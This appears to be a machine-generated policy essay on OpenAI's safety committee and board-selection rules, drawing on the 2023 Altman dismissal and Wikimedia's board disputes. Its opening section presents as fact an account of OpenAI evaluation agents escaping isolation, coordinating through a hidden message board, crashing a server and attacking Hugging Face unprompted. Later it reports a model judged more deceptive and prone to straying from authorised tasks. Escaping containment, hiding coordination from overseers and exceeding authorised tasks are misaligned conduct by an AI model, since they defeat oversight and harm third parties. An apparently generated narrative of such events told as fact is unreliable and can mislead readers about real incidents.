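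The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was a harder test. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models with some of their safeguards reduced. The AI agents got out of their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face's systems, though OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed them to target the company. Not For Private Gain gives this sequence:

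- On 12 May, agents that were supposed to be isolated began using an improvised message board. An OpenAI team noticed that month but did not understand its significance.
- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.
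- The agents regained access to the internet and carried out more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face over a weekend. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July.
- On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. On the same day it announced that Vélez and Vince were joining its boards.

Employees made the known decisions in this sequence, and there is no public evidence that anyone consulted the committee. The power to halt releases could not have prevented the attack, because the models were still in training and testing. The committee's authority to oversee model development might have prevented it if its members had known about the message board in May or the crashed server in July.

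The committee could hardly have acted on an attack that OpenAI took about a week to recognise as its own, but that does not excuse it over the earlier warnings. Either nobody told the committee about them, in which case it knew only what the company chose to pass on, as the board did in 2023, or it was told and let the evaluations resume. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation of the incident. That investigation ought to cover what the committee knew, which its own members are badly placed to judge.

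Government officials intervened rather than leave the matter to the board. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI about the attack on 4 August. California's attorney general was investigating by early September, and the state sued OpenAI in November. The Los Angeles Times reported that the suit alleged the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

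The committee probably made its next major decision within weeks. In August OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra in early September. At the start of September, its published safety framework still did not specify the safeguards that a model with such abilities would need. The committee has the final say on releases, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting. It therefore presumably approved Astra. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by then, so it is not known whether the committee set conditions. Christiano joined a few days after the release.

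On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and said that month, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

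Giving up a planned release costs money, so the episode shows that OpenAI will sometimes put test results ahead of revenue. It shows little about the board, because no public account identifies who made the decision. The committee may have ordered it, agreed to it, or heard about it afterward. Managers may also have acted because they expected the committee to refuse the release, in which case the committee influenced the decision without visibly acting.

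### The missing mission report

The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and that report could answer some of these questions. OpenAI had not published one by early September 2026 and does not appear to have done so by early December.

The memorandum requires an annual report without setting an exact date. Counting from the restructuring, the first report was due by 28 October 2026, but OpenAI could argue that any date in 2026 meets the requirement. The Foundation's tax filing, which became public in December, covers its finances and does not replace the report.

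Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain how the committee had used its powers, how it had learned of safety incidents, what staff and money it had, and which directors the company considered independent. The memorandum requires none of this. It also has the company write the report, so the company would be describing the performance of its own supervisors. A member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition has already urged California's attorney general to revisit the whole agreement, according to a press release from the Economic Security Project.

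### Telling an independent board from a compliant one

A board that isn't independent can still comply with the memorandum by filling two seats with nonprofit-only directors, attending the training and publishing a report. It would act differently from an independent board only when the mission required something that the company's managers did not want, so those are the decisions worth looking for.

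Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose an observer initially thinks the board is equally likely to be independent or compliant. If an independent board had a 90 percent chance of requesting a couple of delays without meeting resistance, and a compliant one had a 60 percent chance, Kolter's testimony would raise the probability of independence from 50 to 60 percent. If an independent board had a 30 percent chance of publicly overruling management on an important release within a few years, and a compliant one had a 3 percent chance, one such decision would raise the probability from 50 to 91 percent.

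On the same assumptions, hearing of no such decision would lower the probability only to about 42 percent. The lack of a known confrontation since 2023 is therefore weak evidence against the board, especially because the committee does most of its work in private. Minutes showing that the committee had imposed a delay over managers' objections would be much stronger evidence than the number of delays.

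Another test does not require a crisis. Under the memorandum, the company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what that means. The board could use this right to get a few engineers who work only for the SSC and can look at test results before managers summarise them. The cost would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, and the committee would no longer depend on managers to tell it when something had gone wrong. Using the right this way needs six votes, at least four of them from people who also sit on the company's board.

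## Would other selection rules have changed the outcome?

In 2023 OpenAI's directors chose and removed one another by simple majority. They had no deadline for filling a seat, and nobody outside the board had a vote. Delaware law would have let the charity adopt different rules, and this section applies five of them to the events of that year. A rule meant to last would have had to be in the certificate of incorporation, because a majority of the directors could change the bylaws at any time.

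The table assumes that each rule applied throughout 2023, that the board still dismissed Altman on 17 November, and that Sutskever still changed sides three days later. The last column shows whether D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley could then have outvoted everyone else on the board.

| Rule | Step it would have changed first | Could the three still win a vote on 20 November? |
|---|---|---|
| The actual rules | | Yes, with three votes of four |
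| A deadline for filling vacancies | The three seats left empty in 2023 | Only with one of three new directors |
| Successors named in advance | The attempt to remove Toner | Probably not |
| An outside body that appoints three of nine directors | The three seats left empty in 2023 | Only with one of the outside body's directors |
| Removal only for cause | The attempt to remove Toner | No, three votes against three |
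| No chief executive on the board | The deadlock over new directors | Yes, with three votes of four or five |

Four of the five rules would probably have left the three directors weaker that Monday than they were, although all five sound like they would protect an independent board.

### A deadline for filling vacancies

Delaware already has a weak version of this rule. Under the Delaware Code, if a nonstock corporation misses its annual election, any member can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to order one. But the court can only order a vote, and at OpenAI the same six people could have split three to three again.

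A deadline therefore needs a default for when nobody can agree. One possible default is a custodian, whom the court can appoint if members are too divided to elect successors or if a board's deadlock threatens the business with irreparable injury. For a charity, the applicant must also send Delaware's attorney general a copy of the request within a week. In *Kleinberg v. Aharon*, the court appointed a custodian for a company near collapse whose six directors were deadlocked, according to the law firm Morris James. FindLaw's *Del. Ct. May Appoint Custodian When Shareholder Deadlock Bars Election of Quorum* describes a board even more like OpenAI's. Five outside directors left that nine-member board in 1999, and the four siblings who remained could not agree. OpenAI would have had trouble meeting either test in the summer of 2023, because the business was thriving and its directors are not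 known to have held an election that failed.

A deadline in the certificate for filling board vacancies could have helped sooner. Reid Hoffman announced his departure in March 2023, so a six-month limit would have required a replacement by September, the month before Toner published her article. Bret Taylor was already a candidate.

A rule requiring the board to fill vacant seats promptly might have prevented Altman's dismissal. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He testified that he had been waiting until most of the board was no longer clearly friendly to Altman, and that departures in 2023 brought this about. If those seats had been filled, he might still have been waiting in November.

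A deadline also helps whichever side prefers the outcome of missing it. If the attorney general could fill any seat that stayed empty for six months, directors who expected to like the attorney general's choice could reject every compromise until the six months were up.

### Successors named in advance

A Delaware director whose resignation takes effect later can vote on the replacement before leaving, unless the certificate or bylaws provide otherwise. Members can also sign a consent that takes effect up to 60 days later. A permanent list of successors would therefore have to be in the charity's rules.

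OpenAI may once have had an informal version of this. Holden Karnofsky, a director, left the board in 2021, the year Toner joined. Both had ties to the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, and from this Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, makes the reasonable guess that Karnofsky picked her for his seat.

With a binding list of successors, nobody could have gained a vote by removing Toner in October 2023, because her chosen successor would have taken the seat. Altman could still have tried to remove her if he objected only to her conduct. The list would also have changed the November settlement, because Toner and McCauley could have chosen successors who shared their interest in safety, which the new initial board lacked. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned about the new directors' lack of "the same kind of safety experience", according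 to Piedmont Exedra.

The rule causes problems when a board removes a director. If removed directors kept the right to name a successor, two people chosen by Altman and Brockman would have joined the board on the day it dismissed Altman. If removed directors lost the right, removing Toner would again have gained a vote. Limiting the right to outside directors would solve that problem, but their successors would have faced the same angry staff, whose letter demanding that every director resign would presumably have covered them too.

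### An outside body that appoints some directors

OpenAI's certificate could have created a separate class of members, such as a group of universities, with the right to elect three of nine directors. The other six directors could have outvoted those three but, under the Delaware Code's default rule for such classes, could not have removed them without cause.

An outside group that can only nominate candidates is in a much weaker position. This was the case at the Wikimedia Foundation, the American nonprofit behind Wikipedia. In 2015 Wikipedia's volunteers voted for three trustees, Dariusz Jemielniak, James Heilman and Denny Vrandečić, according to White's timeline of the events that followed. Heilman, a Canadian emergency physician, received more than 1,800 votes.

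On 28 December 2015 the board removed Heilman by eight votes to two. Only he and Jemielniak voted against, according to *The crisis at New Montgomery Street* (2016), an article in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper. So Vrandečić, whom the volunteers had also chosen, must have voted for removal.

The Wikimedia Foundation's board at first gave no reason for removing Heilman. Its bylaws let a majority remove any trustee at any time, with or without cause (The Signpost, *WMF Board dismisses community-elected trustee*, 2015). A later statement said the other trustees lacked confidence in his "discretion, judgment, and ability to maintain confidential Board information" (quoted in The Signpost, *The WMF's age of discontent*, 2016). Heilman called this an attempt to discredit him. In *Transparency* (2016), he wrote that the trustees kept giving "mutual trust" as the main factor,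 and that arguments over how open the foundation should be had defined his time on the board. Both sides had reputations to protect, and the published explanations are too vague to settle who was right.

Heilman's votes did not protect him from removal because the volunteers had no legal power to elect anyone. The foundation is a Florida corporation, and a reader of The Signpost quoted a Florida rule, much like Delaware's, that only the group that elects a director can remove them. The reader suggested that the trustees probably appointed all their own members legally and treated the volunteers' vote as a recommendation. The volunteers chose Heilman again in 2017, and he returned to the board.

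Three outside appointees with real protection would have changed the vote on Altman at OpenAI. Dismissing him would have taken five of nine votes, so the four directors would have had to persuade at least one appointee. Someone new to the dispute might have asked for more evidence and a better plan for telling the staff, but might also have told Altman about the plan to dismiss him.

The outside body also has to be independent of the company. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, is a separate organisation whose trustees appoint its members, but Meta appoints the trustees. Outside appointees may also struggle to get information. Another reader of The Signpost claimed, second-hand, that Heilman had gone months without access to financial documents that other trustees could see. That is weak evidence about Wikimedia, but the majority on any board could withhold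 documents from an unwelcome colleague.

### Removal only for cause

Delaware law usually lets members remove directors without cause. The main exception is a staggered board, where only some directors face election each year. Members can then remove a director only for cause, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) goes further for the bodies that advise AI companies on ethics. It recommends that removing a member require both a special majority and a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and that members never be removed for the substance of their decisions. A rule like that would probably have protected Toner in October 2023. Her colleagues could have argued that publicly criticising OpenAI was misconduct, but they would have had to do so openly and risk losing in court.

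Under the same rule, Altman and Brockman would have remained directors. The board could still have dismissed Altman as chief executive, but with both men still on it, the other four directors would have had to call a meeting instead of signing a consent. The notice for that meeting would have given Altman two days to win back the one vote he needed.

If the vote had gone ahead anyway, Altman and Brockman would have kept their seats through the crisis. Once Sutskever changed sides, the board would have been split three to three and could not have restored Altman as CEO or elected new directors. The directors could have argued, perhaps successfully, that Altman's lack of candour was cause for removing him from the board as well, but their announcement made no accusation against Brockman.

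Leaving removal to a court would protect directors even more. In *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael* (2012), a Delaware judge noted substantial authority that the court cannot remove a disloyal director unless a statute allows it. The statute first requires either a felony conviction connected with the director's duties or a judgment that the director was disloyal to the corporation. In a later case, the court must then find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm.

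All this takes time. In a case published by Delaware Courts (2026), a woman asked the court in March 2025 to confirm that she was a director of a charity. The court did not issue its opinion until April 2026, even though the attorney general agreed that it should confirm her election and disputed only the effective date.

### No chief executive on the board

Delaware lets a corporation set qualifications for its directors, so one sentence in the certificate of incorporation could have kept the chief executive off the board. Of the five rules, this one would have done the most to help the directors who dismissed Altman.

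Without Altman, the board of late 2023 would have had five members, three of whom did not work for OpenAI. If all three agreed, they could have filled the empty seats over the other two members' objections. They could also have dismissed Altman at a meeting without Sutskever's vote. After the crisis, Altman could not have joined the board in March 2024 or voted on the directors elected later.

A rule keeping the chief executive out of nominations would not stop him from changing the board by getting directors to leave. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) reported that Altman had asked Hoffman to leave and was adamant about it, although Hoffman described his departure as voluntary. Brockman testified that he had supported removing Toner. According to *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*, he had also wanted D'Angelo off the board, or at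 least out of some discussions, after Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT.

Altman or Brockman had wanted three of the six outside directors of early 2023 to leave or step back. They had arguable reasons, since Hoffman and D'Angelo both had competing businesses. But three departures would have halved the number of outside directors without anyone nominating a new one. A ban on nominations would also have to cover removals and requests to resign, and it would be very hard to enforce in private conversations.

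The ban would also have done little about the talks of November 2023, when Altman was neither a director nor chief executive.

### Why executives might help choose directors

There are good reasons to consult the people who run an organisation about who should oversee it. OpenAI's own researchers would have known better than most people which candidates understood AI. Executives can also help with recruitment, since a good candidate may turn down a seat if the chief executive plainly does not want them there.

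Trust matters too, because directors depend on people inside the company for information. Schuett and colleagues expect an ethics board of employees to get information more easily and understand the company better than an outside board, but to find it harder to oppose management. A chief executive who sees the directors as intruders might tell them only what the law requires.

The last argument is weaker at OpenAI, where the outside directors shared a board with three of the company's leaders and still felt that they could not rely on what Altman told them. Under a reasonable compromise, executives could suggest candidates and comment on others, only outside directors would vote, and the board would publish who suggested each candidate. This would not have prevented every bad appointment, but outsiders could at least have seen who suggested each director.

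### Could any rule have withstood the staff?

Toner and McCauley agreed to leave the board, without being voted off, because nearly all of OpenAI's employees were threatening to quit. No rule about choosing directors could have made those employees stay, so on this view none of the five rules would have changed the outcome.

This objection has a lot of merit. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Some employees joined the protest without being won over. According to a trial report on Sarkari Forms, Campbell shared the outgoing directors' interest in safety but backed Altman's return because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Schuett and colleagues had listed a threat by employees to leave, perhaps in an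 open letter, among the things that could make a company obey its ethics board, but OpenAI's employees used that threat against the board of directors.

The objection is probably right that Altman would have returned under any of the five rules once the staff had revolted. But forcing directors out is easier than deciding who replaces them. In January 2016, Wikimedia's volunteers were still angry about Heilman, whom they could not make the trustees take back. The Signpost's *Vote of no confidence; WMF trustees speak out* (2016) reported on their campaign against Arnnon Geshuri, a newly appointed trustee who had been involved in a dispute over technology companies' hiring practices. A call for him to go gathered 70 supporters in little more than a day. The vote had no legal force, but Geshuri left the board later that month.

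OpenAI's employees had much more power than Wikimedia's volunteers, but they could not elect a director either. Only the old board could, so it was able to bargain over its successors and keep Altman off the board until March 2024. If the certificate had let investors fill vacancies, they could have taken control of the board when the old directors resigned.

Rules can also determine how long the pressure has to last. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that people meant to control an AI company need time as well as authority, information and independence. They point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a limit set in calmer times. Similarly, a charity could require 30 days between agreeing on a new director and giving that person a vote.

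Suppose, for illustration, that a threat to resign has a 5 percent chance of ending each day, because some employees change their minds or the rival employer withdraws its offer. The threat would then have a 77 percent chance of lasting five days and a 21 percent chance of lasting 30 days.

But the staff might have carried out their threat to leave, and a month would have been plenty of time for hundreds of them to move to Microsoft. If the waiting period had applied to removals too, Altman would also have had a month to save his seat. OpenAI would still have needed a chief executive the employees were willing to work for during those 30 days.
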